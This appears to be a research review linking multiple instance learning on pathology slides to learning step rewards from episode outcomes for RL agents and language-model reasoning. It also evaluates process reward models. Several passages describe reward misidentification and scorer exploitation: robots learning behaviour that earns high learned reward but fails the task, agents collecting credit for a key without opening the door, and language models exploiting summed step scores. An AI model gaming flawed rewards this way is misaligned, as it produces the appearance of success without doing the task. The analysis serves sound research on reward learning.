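Javed and colleagues designed additive pooling so that users could compute exactly how much each region contributes to a slide's prediction. These contributions, $c(a_i h_i)$, add up to the bag score. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) counts their model as one of only two slide classifiers that are interpretable by design, but argues that a heatmap of the contributions is of limited use to pathologists.

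According to Jang and Kwon, Javed and colleagues also proved that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values. In game theory, a participant's Shapley value is the average change in the total when that participant joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. Jang and Kwon object that the proof treats $a_i h_i$ as a feature of instance $i$ alone, although $a_i$ depends on the whole bag.

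The objection matters if removing an instance changes the other weights. In the earlier example of a bag with opposing evidence, instance A contributes −0.6 (a weight of 0.6 times class evidence of −1) and instance B contributes +1.2 (0.4 times +3). If removing one instance doesn't change the other's weight, these contributions are also the Shapley values.

But a softmax rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, so A alone scores −1, B alone scores 3, and the two together score 0.6. Adding A changes the score by −1 if it arrives first and by −2.4 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is −1.7. B's is 2.3. The contributions are no longer proportional to the Shapley values, so Jang and Kwon are right about models whose weights adjust in this way. But the contributions still add up exactly to the prediction for the full bag, which is enough for a user who wants to know how the model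 reached its score. This doesn't show whether a patch with a high contribution contains tumour.

### CausalMIL

In *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep the maximum but change how the model represents each instance. Their model, CausalMIL, is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. They assume that some of these numbers describe what makes an instance positive, such as the strokes of a 4, while others describe features that come from its bag, such as the stain on a slide.

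Many bags should help to separate a tumour's appearance from the slide's stain. Patches from the same slide show what its stain looks like, and tumours from different slides show what stays the same when the stain changes. Zhang and colleagues compare this to working out an object's shape from its shadows under different lights.

During training, a linear classifier scores every instance in a bag, and the model predicts the bag label from the highest-scoring one alone. It also reconstructs only that image. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model therefore gains little by storing features that the whole bag shares.

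They prove that, under certain assumptions, enough sufficiently different bags determine the hidden numbers up to their order and scale or similar transformations. The proof doesn't cover separating causes from inherited features. They support that step by arguing that a linear classifier can't use features that vary from bag to bag. But it can if those features vary with the label, as staining does when one hospital sends mostly tumours.

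The table compares instance-level AUPRC on bags of digits, bags of clothing images and colon tissue. About 5% of the instances in the digit bags are positive.

| Model | Digits | Clothing | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.702 | 0.329 | 0.491 |
| Attention weights | 0.776 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| CausalMIL | 0.981 | 0.822 | 0.878 |

CausalMIL did far better than mi-Net, although both take a maximum over instance scores, so how a model represents instances can matter more than how it pools them. Attention weights also beat mi-Net on all three datasets, which is unexpected given Jang and Kwon's conclusions favouring instance pooling over attention.

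The advantage didn't appear in Liu and colleagues' later experiment on ordinary CAMELYON16 slides, where CausalMIL's patch F1 was slightly lower than mi-Net's. Those models used feature vectors precomputed by another network, which may leave less for CausalMIL to improve.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether CausalMIL avoids relying on a shortcut. They coloured digits red or green so that colour predicted the label in training but the opposite label at test time. CausalMIL, trained with only bag labels, got 89.2% of the test digits right, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary classifier with access to instance labels and 68.8% for the best of the methods designed for such shifts. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the experiment flips 25% of the labels at random, and a model that uses only shape can match only about 75% of such labels, well below 89.2%. Zhang and colleagues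 probably tested CausalMIL on cleaner labels than the other methods faced, since they took most of the other figures from an earlier paper.

### Training an instance classifier directly

Another option is to train on individual instances from the start, as Qu and colleagues do with a method called INS. Every patch from a negative slide keeps its known negative label throughout training. INS gives each patch from a positive slide a provisional label using two prototypes, which are feature vectors typical of each class. It trains the instance classifier on these labels, then uses the classifier's predictions to update the prototypes. Training also pulls together the features of patches with the same predicted class and pushes the rest apart.

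Once the instance classifier is good enough, Qu and colleagues classify a slide by averaging its patch scores. They report better results than earlier methods for both instances and bags, in tests on artificial bags of photographs and on slides of breast, lung and cervical cancer. The risk is that the model trains on its own mistakes. Patches from negative slides can correct these mistakes, but only for kinds of tissue that occur on those slides.

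Wu and colleagues add a similar step to an existing attention model. After ordinary training, they take the 5% of patches with the highest attention on each slide, give them the slide's label and train the attention network on them as an instance classifier. If progress stalls, they gradually raise the share to as much as 20%. On a slide with 1% tumour, at least four fifths of the patches in the top 5% are healthy and therefore get the wrong label.

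They compared this with the original attention model and with WENO, which trains an instance classifier on attention scores:

| Training | Digits: bag AUC | Digits: instance AUC | Colon: bag AUC | Colon: instance AUC | CAMELYON16: bag AUC | CAMELYON16: instance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag labels only | 0.924 | 0.476 | 0.997 | 0.338 | 0.905 | 0.717 |
| WENO | 0.921 | 0.798 | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.949 | 0.790 |
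| Wu and colleagues | 0.925 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.953 | 0.940 |

On CAMELYON16, training on instances improved the slide predictions as well as the patch scores, so improving instance scores doesn't always reduce bag accuracy. On the colon data, however, the instance AUC was only 0.605 even though the bag AUC was perfect. Those bags are artificial slides in which tumour never appears without lymphoid tissue, so copying the tumour label onto highly weighted patches may have trained the model to classify some lymphoid tissue as tumour.

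Wu and colleagues nevertheless say they have proved that their method is learnable for instances. Their proof shows that each instance's score depends only on that instance, as Jang and Kwon's condition requires. But Jang and Kwon present the condition as necessary, not sufficient, and a model that scores every instance 0.5 also satisfies it.

### What a few instance labels could add

None of these designs can rule out an instance that always appears with the cause, like the fork beside every spoon. The training data for INS contains no fork with a known negative label, CausalMIL can pick the fork as the highest-scoring instance, and a conjunctive model can give it both a high score and a high weight.

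A single fork labeled negative would reveal the mistake. Bag labels already rule out most wrong answers, so a few instance labels might be enough to choose among the rest. Instance labels would help most when someone already suspects a particular co-occurring feature, such as ink or inflamed tissue, and can label examples of it.

The experiments so far give more evidence about having every instance label than about having a few. On abdominal CT scans, Harvey and colleagues' attention model had a slice AUC of 0.526 after training on scan labels, and adding Normal Guidance raised it to 0.663. A classifier trained on the labels of every slice reached 0.717. More labels would clearly help the plain attention model, but even a full set leaves many errors with these features. On chest scans, Normal Guidance already nearly matched the classifier trained on every slice label, so adding a few slice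 labels could hardly have improved its result.

For smaller sets, the best evidence comes from Choe and colleagues' tests on photographs, where training directly on a few labelled images per class usually worked better than using them to tune a bag-trained model. It isn't clear how well this would transfer to tumours, which vary more than a bird's outline does.

A small set is also useful for testing. With 50 positive and 50 negative instances and a true AUC of 0.8, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. That would be enough to distinguish Jang and Kwon's attention model (0.732) from their conjunctive one (0.952), but not a model at 0.80 from one at 0.85. The approximation assumes independent instances, so the patches should come from many slides.

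Finding the positives may take more work than labelling them. If 1% of patches are tumour, a random sample needs about 5,000 patches to include 50 with tumour. Labelling the highest-scoring patches is much faster and quickly shows whether a model gives high scores to ink or to tissue that often appears alongside tumour. But it can't show which tumours the model has missed, because those patches have low scores.

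## What the bag results predict for step rewards inferred from outcomes

The same problem arises when developers train an AI system to act over many steps but know only how each attempt, or episode, ended. For example, a program can cheaply check the final answer to a maths problem, but paying experts to check every line of the reasoning is expensive. Many training methods therefore infer step rewards, which are scores for single steps, from the outcomes of whole episodes. In MIL terms, the episode is the bag, the step is the instance and the outcome is the bag label.

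*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drew this parallel for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) drew it for the written reasoning of language models.

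A simpler approach is to give every step of an episode the same credit instead of inferring a reward for each one. GRPO, a common way to train language models, does this (*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, 2026). It is much like copying a slide's label onto all its patches.

### Two ways from steps to an outcome

If one wrong step is enough to make a solution fail, the standard MIL assumption applies, with failure as the positive label. A success then means that every step is correct, while a failure means only that at least one step is wrong.

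In other tasks, the outcome is a return, meaning the total of the rewards that the steps earned:

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

An episode's return is an aggregate label, like the share of positives in a bag. The usual approach, which *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) calls return decomposition, is to fit a model whose step rewards add up to the observed returns. As with proportions, a model can match every return and still assign the wrong rewards to individual steps.

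Adding up step scores can be badly misleading when every step has to be right. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, so the sum is high, but all 100 are right in only 37% of attempts.

### The key and the door

Suppose an agent has to take a key and then open a door. In the training data, every successful episode contains both steps and returns 1, and every failed episode contains neither and returns 0. If no other step can earn a reward, the returns require only that

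$$r(\text{key}) + r(\text{door}) = 1.$$

Any split that satisfies this equation predicts every return perfectly. The table shows the total reward for three kinds of episode under four such splits, assuming each step happens at most once.

| r(key) | r(door) | Neither step | Key only | Key and door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

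The top row shows the true reward. The even split assigns the key the wrong reward, but an agent trained on it would still do best by opening the door. With $r(\text{key}) = 1$, opening the door adds nothing, so with even a slight time penalty, the best policy is to take the key and stop. The agent then earns the full inferred reward but a true return of 0. If it can drop the key and take it again, it can collect the reward repeatedly. In the last row, opening the door reduces the agent's inferred reward.

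A single episode in which the agent takes the key, never opens the door and gets a return of 0 would be enough to determine both rewards, because it forces $r(\text{key}) = 0$ and so $r(\text{door}) = 1$. This episode plays the same role as the photograph of a fork without a spoon.

The agent can't open the door without the key, so the key matters even with a reward of 0. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) describes another way to assign credit, by replaying an episode with one action changed and the same chance events. Without the key, the return falls from 1 to 0, so the key gets a credit of 1. The door also gets 1, so the credits add up to twice the return. Shapley values would give each step 0.5. A step score can therefore be right as a reward but wrong as a measure of causal importance, or the other way round.

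Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give conditions under which returns are enough. They fit step rewards to the returns of $n$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and prove that the error in the predicted return of a policy is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all actions in all states, of how often the policy takes the action to how often it occurs in the data. If the policy does something 100 times as often as it occurs in the data, $C$ is at least 100, and the same guarantee needs at least 100 times as many episodes as with $C = 1$. In the key example, no agent in the data walks away with the key, so $C$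 is infinite for a policy that does, and the bound guarantees nothing.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that, with good coverage, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally much harder than learning from step labels. Emadi replies that long reasoning falls outside this result because $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps. In Emadi's model, each further step shrinks the difference that an earlier good or bad step makes to the outcome. If the signal has strength $\Delta^2$ and each step multiplies it by $\eta$, outcomes are informative about roughly the last

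$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps. With $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 episodes, that is 47 steps. Ten times as many episodes would add only 14 more. Patches on a slide have no such distance from the label, so the bag results may be too optimistic about the early steps of long episodes.

### Where steps differ from patches

The value of a step can depend on the steps before it. In one of Early and colleagues' tasks, an agent moves around a plane and earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited a key zone. The same position therefore deserves a reward in one episode and none in another. Jang and Kwon's rule that an instance's score may depend only on that instance would guarantee mistakes here, unless the instance includes the history.

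Early and colleagues used a recurrent network to keep track of earlier steps. In one version, the network predicted the return from its final memory, and they took the change in its prediction at each step as that step's reward. These rewards were often poor, probably because training never used them. In another version, the network scored every step, and training fitted the sum of the scores to the return. The two versions differ in the same way as embedding pooling and instance pooling.

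Jia, Fang and colleagues include the history by making each instance a prefix, meaning a step together with everything before it. Once a prefix contains an error, so does every longer one, so the last prefix alone determines the label. A model can therefore predict outcomes from the last prefix while scoring all the earlier ones arbitrarily. When they trained a model with max pooling, its error scores in failed solutions stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. Max pooling stops a model from using the absence of poison as evidence, but it doesn't prevent this failure.

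Their alternative is a weighted average of the prefix scores $p_t$, with weights proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$, so that every prefix contributes. If the only error in a ten-step solution is in the last step, and a scorer gives the correct prefixes 0 and the last one 1, the solution gets an error score of 0.94 with $\alpha = 0.2$ but only 0.23 with $\alpha = 1$. Training with $\alpha = 1$ would therefore push this perfect scorer to raise its scores for correct prefixes. Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that the true labels are the unique best fit if $\alpha$ is small enough, but they warn that very small values leave some erroneous prefixes with too little training signal.

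The proof also requires a condition much like Doran and Ray's, that correct prefixes don't appear almost exclusively in failed solutions. This condition can easily fail on hard problems. If a model never solves a problem, its correct opening steps on that problem appear only in failed solutions, just like its mistakes.

A right answer can also follow wrong reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. In MIL terms, the wrong steps are then positive instances in a negative bag, which Doran and Ray's conditions forbid. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls such solutions false positives and describes them as the main weakness of training on final answers.

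A model sometimes notices and repairs its mistake, so an episode can contain an error and still succeed for a good reason. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest removing whatever the model has retracted and scoring only the argument that remains. If the model doesn't repair the mistake, later steps build on it, and it is unclear whether those steps count as correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore defines the task as finding the first error.

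The biggest advantage of steps is that developers can often restart an episode from a given step and sample new endings, which is impossible with a patch of tissue. In the key example, some of the new endings would probably leave the door shut, which would supply the missing kind of episode. If the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts from the start and in 60% once it has the key, then taking the key raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points. A fixed collection of bags offers no environment to rerun and no model of one, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that finding out what would have happened after a different action requires one or the other.

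Jia, Fang and colleagues object that restarts measure how likely the model is to succeed after a step, not whether the step is correct, so a correct step can get a low score because the model tends to go wrong later. Emadi notes that the outcomes of restarts from the same point are usually correlated. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.1, even a thousand restarts give no more information than ten independent ones.

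Finally, a heatmap doesn't change the slide, but training on step rewards changes the agent's behavior. Optimization favours whatever earns a high score, including anything the scorer overrates. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, learned step rewards from comparisons between whole episodes, then trained simulated robots on them:

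| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward tracked how far forward the spoon had moved, not how close it was to the mouth, so it rewarded moving the spoon behind the patient's head. On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the problem was in the reward rather than the optimization.

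How the step rewards are combined also matters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that summing them is a main reason language models learn to exploit step scorers. In a sum, the rewards for many easy steps can outweigh a low reward for a fatal one. The survey reports that using the minimum of the future rewards instead substantially reduces the problem.

### When wrong credit is harmless

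An agent can learn the right policy from the wrong step rewards, as the even split between key and door shows. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large class of harmless changes. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

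to its reward, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The reason is that the added terms cancel over an episode, except at its two ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped return of an episode of $N$ steps as

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

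where $U$ is the original return. The agent can't influence its starting state $s_0$. If the potential of the final state $s_N$ is always 0, shaping therefore changes the return of every episode from that start by the same amount.

If we shape the true rewards for the key and the door with $\gamma = 1$, setting $\Phi = 2$ while the agent is holding the key in front of the closed door and 0 otherwise, taking the key earns 2 and opening the door earns $1 - 2 = -1$. These are the rewards in the last row of the table, which looked the most harmful. But shaping also subtracts 2 if the episode ends while the agent still has the key, so taking the key and stopping earns 0 in total, while taking the key and then opening the door earns 1. The split in the table was harmful only because it left out this subtraction.

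The chance of success can also serve as a potential. With the figures from the restarts, taking the key earns 0.3, opening the door earns 0.4, and giving up while holding the key earns −0.6. Every total is 0.3 below the true return, so the ranking of episodes doesn't change. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove a general version of this, in which the reward for an action is how much it changes the expected return under any fixed policy. They warn that using the expected return itself as the reward can lead to worse policies. In this example, an agent would receive 0.6 for every step it stood still holding the key, whereas the change in expected return would give it nothing.

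Rewards based on changes in value are also easier to compare across different ways of dividing an episode into steps. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that cutting a step into smaller pieces changes the credit each piece gets but not the total.

The guarantee fails if the final potential depends on what the agent did. Grześ gives an example with two exits, worth 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the exit worth 0 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, including when it runs out of time, prevents this.

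The added reward must also have the potential form. Ng and colleagues show that any other addition may change the best policy unless one knows more about the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. A potential-based reward would have penalised it for the part of each circle that led away from the goal.

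Whether inferred step rewards meet these conditions depends mainly on the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a reward function that exactly reproduces the return of every possible episode can differ from the true one only by potential-based shaping and in situations that no episode can reach. Neither difference changes the best policy in that environment, though they also show that the differences can matter in an environment that works differently. In the same environment, then, wrong credit harms training only through episodes that the data leave out or that the model fits badly.

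One extra episode forces $r(\text{key}) = 0$ only if the model can't also assign a reward to ending with the key in hand. If it can, it could still assign 2 to the key, −1 to the door and −2 to that ending, but these are the harmless shaped rewards described earlier.

Real data never cover every possible episode, and ordinary training doesn't force a scorer's errors to take the potential form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which episodes score best, and that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends using a language model's scores as the potential and adding the differences in potential to the real reward. Bad scores may then slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

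Step scores can leave the best policy unchanged and still be untrustworthy as judgments of individual steps. Potential-based shaping can add 1,000 points to the reward for a useless step and subtract them from the reward for the next one. Someone using those scores to find a mistake would look in the wrong place.

### Four predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the bag results, not findings about step rewards. They apply to scorers trained on a fixed set of episodes and their outcomes. Restarts add information, so they should weaken all four effects.

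**Among scorers that all predict outcomes well, the best at predicting outcomes will often not be the best at locating errors.** The better slide classifiers on CAMELYON16 showed this pattern. Short episodes may be an exception, since bag and instance performance agreed better in small bags. One could test the prediction on long solutions in which experts have marked the first error, by ranking several scorers on how well they predict outcomes and again on how well they locate that error. A strong correlation between the two rankings would count against the prediction.

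**Scorers will catch the most obvious error and miss others.** One flagged error is enough to predict a failure, so training on outcomes does little to teach a scorer to detect the rest. When the instances are prefixes, the scorer should therefore flag errors late. If step 3 contains a subtle mistake and step 8 a glaring one, the error score will tend to rise at step 8. Researchers could check this by planting both kinds of error in correct solutions and varying which comes first.

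**Features common to successful episodes will get credit, whether or not they help**, just as a fork would if it appeared beside every spoon. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can mistake running right for the goal. In written reasoning, the feature might be a habit such as restating the question. Adding it to failed solutions and scoring them again would show how much credit it gets. Harmless features that are common in failures should likewise be scored as errors.

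**Retrained scorers should agree on outcomes more than on steps.** With ABMIL on tissue slides and MILES on lung scans, instance scores varied more between training runs than bag predictions did. To test this for step rewards, one could train several scorers on random samples of the same episodes, then compare, for each pair, which solutions they classify as failures and which steps they flag. The comparison should leave out cases that neither scorer flags, as the lung-scan comparison did.

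## What measurements of inferred step rewards show

Checking an inferred step reward requires independent knowledge of the steps. In a simulation, experimenters write the reward function themselves, so they know the right score for every step. For written reasoning, experts can mark the first mistake in a solution. If a task can be restarted partway through, experimenters can also measure how much a step changes the chance of success. Few of the studies that used these checks were designed to test anything like the four predictions, so some of the evidence is indirect.

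### Predicting returns and recovering rewards

The first prediction was that the model that best predicts outcomes will often not be the best at scoring steps. Early and colleagues tested this most directly, because they knew the true reward of every step.

In four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns reward in a treasure zone, but the reward also depends on something its position doesn't show. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step it spends in the zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each one afterwards. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Key, the agent must visit a key zone first, and in Charger, the reward grows with the time it has spent in a charging zone. The fifth task, Lunar Lander, requires a spacecraft to spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover.

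The four models learned from episode returns alone. One had no memory and scored each step by itself. Another predicted the return from its final memory, and its step rewards were the changes in its prediction. The other two scored every step and added up the scores, one using memory alone and the other using memory and a direct view of the current step. The table shows mean squared errors on three of the tasks. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

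| Model | Timer: return | Timer: step | Key: return | Key: step | Lunar Lander: return | Lunar Lander: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8 | 0.217 | 7.764 | 0.011 | 2.297 | 7.484 |
| Return from final memory | 3.151 | 101.8 | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.416 | 120.2 |
| Sum of scores, memory only | 7.313 | 0.263 | 0.488 | 0.002 | 1.223 | 9.336 |
| Sum of scores, memory and current step | 0.605 | 0.073 | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 7.365 |

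On Lunar Lander, the model that predicts the return from its final memory had the lowest return error and the highest step error. On Timer, its return error was about 40 times lower than that of the model without memory, but its step error was more than 450 times higher.

The model in the last row had the lowest step error on all five tasks and the lowest return error on three. Most of the disagreement between the return error and step error rankings comes from the model that never used step scores in training. Among the three models that add up step scores, the one with the lowest return error also had the lowest step error in every task.

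A model can also get a low step error by predicting rewards near zero. True rewards in Timer are 1, −1 or 0, so a model that predicted 0 for every step would have a squared error equal to the share of steps spent in the treasure zone. The model without memory can't tell whether the zone is currently good or bad, so its error of 0.217 probably reflects guesses near zero.

### Choosing solutions and finding mistakes

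Early results for language models were encouraging. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a scorer on grade-school problems to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed 85% of the time with human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on.

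Part of this gap is expected, because the opening steps of a failed solution are often correct and a scorer can't predict a later mistake. But the result was similar for final steps alone, so this can't be the whole explanation. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that the finding may hold only for problems where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

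On harder problems, solutions with a right final answer contain wrong steps more often. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first error in 3,400 solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, the problem set that Uesato and colleagues used. The share was 18.8% on MATH, which has competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. In MIL terms, about half the negative bags in the hardest set contain a positive instance. The true shares could be different, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions when too few experts agreed about them.

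In ProcessBench, a scorer must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. On seven-step solutions, random guessing can reach an F1 of about 15%.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proposed an elegant way to get step rewards from outcomes alone. They start with a reference language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and train a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$. The score of a whole solution $y$ is

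$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes this score high for solutions with right answers and low for the others. A language model writes its text in order, so the score splits exactly into one term per step:

$$r(y) = \sum_t r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Yuan and colleagues use $r_t$ as the step reward. They prove that the running total after step $t$ is

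$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. The proof is short. Since $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, averaging it over the possible endings leaves the same ratio for the part already written.

So the running total exactly forecasts the model's own score $r$, not the true outcome. The equation holds for any $\pi_\theta$, however badly trained. If $r$ rewards a shortcut, the step rewards will reflect that shortcut.

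Yuan and colleagues tested how well their scorers choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems. The best version picked a right answer 50.4% of the time on average. A scorer trained on sampled continuations reached 47.8% and needed far more computation. Further training on step labels didn't help, though those labels also came from sampled continuations and were noisy. These results all measure the choice of whole solutions, so they can't show whether the step rewards are right.

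Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. In their best-of-8 test, a scorer picks one of eight solutions to the same problem, and the result is the share of picks with the right answer. They also measured F1 on ProcessBench. The scorers included two EurusPRM models, which use Yuan and colleagues' method.

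Some of the other scorers learned from continuations sampled by restarting from each step, which adds information beyond a fixed set of outcomes. Each step's label depends on how many of the new endings reach the right answer.

| Scorer | Training labels | Best-of-8 | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Whole solutions | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions | 62.0 | 31.3 |
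| Experimental model | Sampled continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Experimental model | AI judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Experimental model | Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and AI judge, where they agree | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and AI judge, where they agree | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The model in the first row has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It was better at choosing solutions but much worse at finding mistakes. The three experimental models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but their best-of-8 results are only a point apart, and none of them beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2.

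Across all 12 scorers in the main comparison, the rank correlation between best-of-8 and F1 is about 0.59. It drops to about 0.32 without the two models in the last rows. Best-of-8 is therefore somewhat useful for judging how well a scorer finds mistakes, but poor for choosing among scorers of similar strength.

Outcomes may contain more information about steps than EurusPRM's low F1 suggests. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) made step labels from the correctness of the final answer, added a term meant to absorb the errors in those labels, and reached an average F1 of 53.0, close to that of the experimental model trained on human labels. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a scorer trained on pseudo-labels and describes step annotations as particularly important for this task. The training method evidently matters a lot,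 as it did for newsgroup posts.

Overall, these results support the prediction, most clearly in Early and colleagues' experiments, where all the models learned from the same episodes. The language-model scorers differ in size and training data as well as in their labels, and nobody has ranked a large set of them after training on identical outcomes. Uesato and colleagues' result is an exception, but it comes from easy problems where outcomes and steps rarely disagree.

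### Late flags and false alarms

The second prediction was that scorers would catch the most obvious error in an episode and miss others, so scorers of prefixes would flag errors late. Jia, Fang and colleagues had already seen an extreme case, where the error scores of a model with max pooling stayed near zero until the last step.

Zhang and colleagues found a milder version in published scorers. Both EurusPRM models and two others, including one trained on sampled continuations, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If position made no difference, the figure would be about 14% for seven-step solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so they conclude that these scorers had shifted towards judging answers instead of reasoning.

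Real mistakes tend to come before the last step. In ProcessBench, a large proportion of first errors fall within the first six steps, even on olympiad problems whose solutions average almost nine steps. But a scorer that gives its lowest score to the last step may also have given the mistake a low score, so this mismatch is only indirect evidence that scorers flag mistakes late.

Scorers trained on outcomes also found errors in flawless solutions, a mistake that wasn't part of the prediction. On OlympiadBench, EurusPRM-Stage1 passed only 19.8% of the flawless solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B passed 56.6%.

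The threshold may be part of the problem. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves that a well-trained outcome scorer estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from the current step. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a correct first step should therefore score about 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it as an error. *AutoPSV* avoids this by looking for a sharp relative drop in the score from one step to the next, which depends less on how hard the problem is.

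A model with a low F1 can therefore still order steps reasonably well, as models with low accuracy did with instances in Doran and Ray's artificial data. An AUC over steps would distinguish poor ordering from a poor threshold, but ProcessBench has no clean labels for the steps after the first error.

There is some evidence that scorers flag errors late. The other half of the prediction, that they catch a glaring mistake but miss a subtler one, is untested. ProcessBench can't test it because it marks only the first error in each solution.

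### Credit for whatever successful episodes contain

The third prediction was that features common in successful episodes would get credit whether or not they help, and harmless features common in failures would lose credit. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot is a clear example, because its learned reward favoured moving the spoon forward.

For written reasoning, a related test is whether a scorer catches wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. A scorer that has learned to credit whatever successful solutions contain should miss more of these mistakes than mistakes that lead to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues published accuracies for all flawed solutions and for those with right answers, from which one can calculate the accuracy for the rest. The table averages results for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. It leaves out GSM8K because that dataset contains only seven flawed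 solutions with right answers.

| Scorer | Training labels | First error found, wrong answer | First error found, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human annotators | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Whole solutions | 27.6% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 11.5% | 5.0% |

The scorer trained on human labels found mistakes about equally often whether the final answer was right or wrong, so mistakes that end in a right answer aren't much harder to spot. The other two scorers did worse when the answer was right, as predicted, but the gap for EurusPRM is only about six percentage points. EurusPRM evidently does more than approve every step that leads to a right answer.

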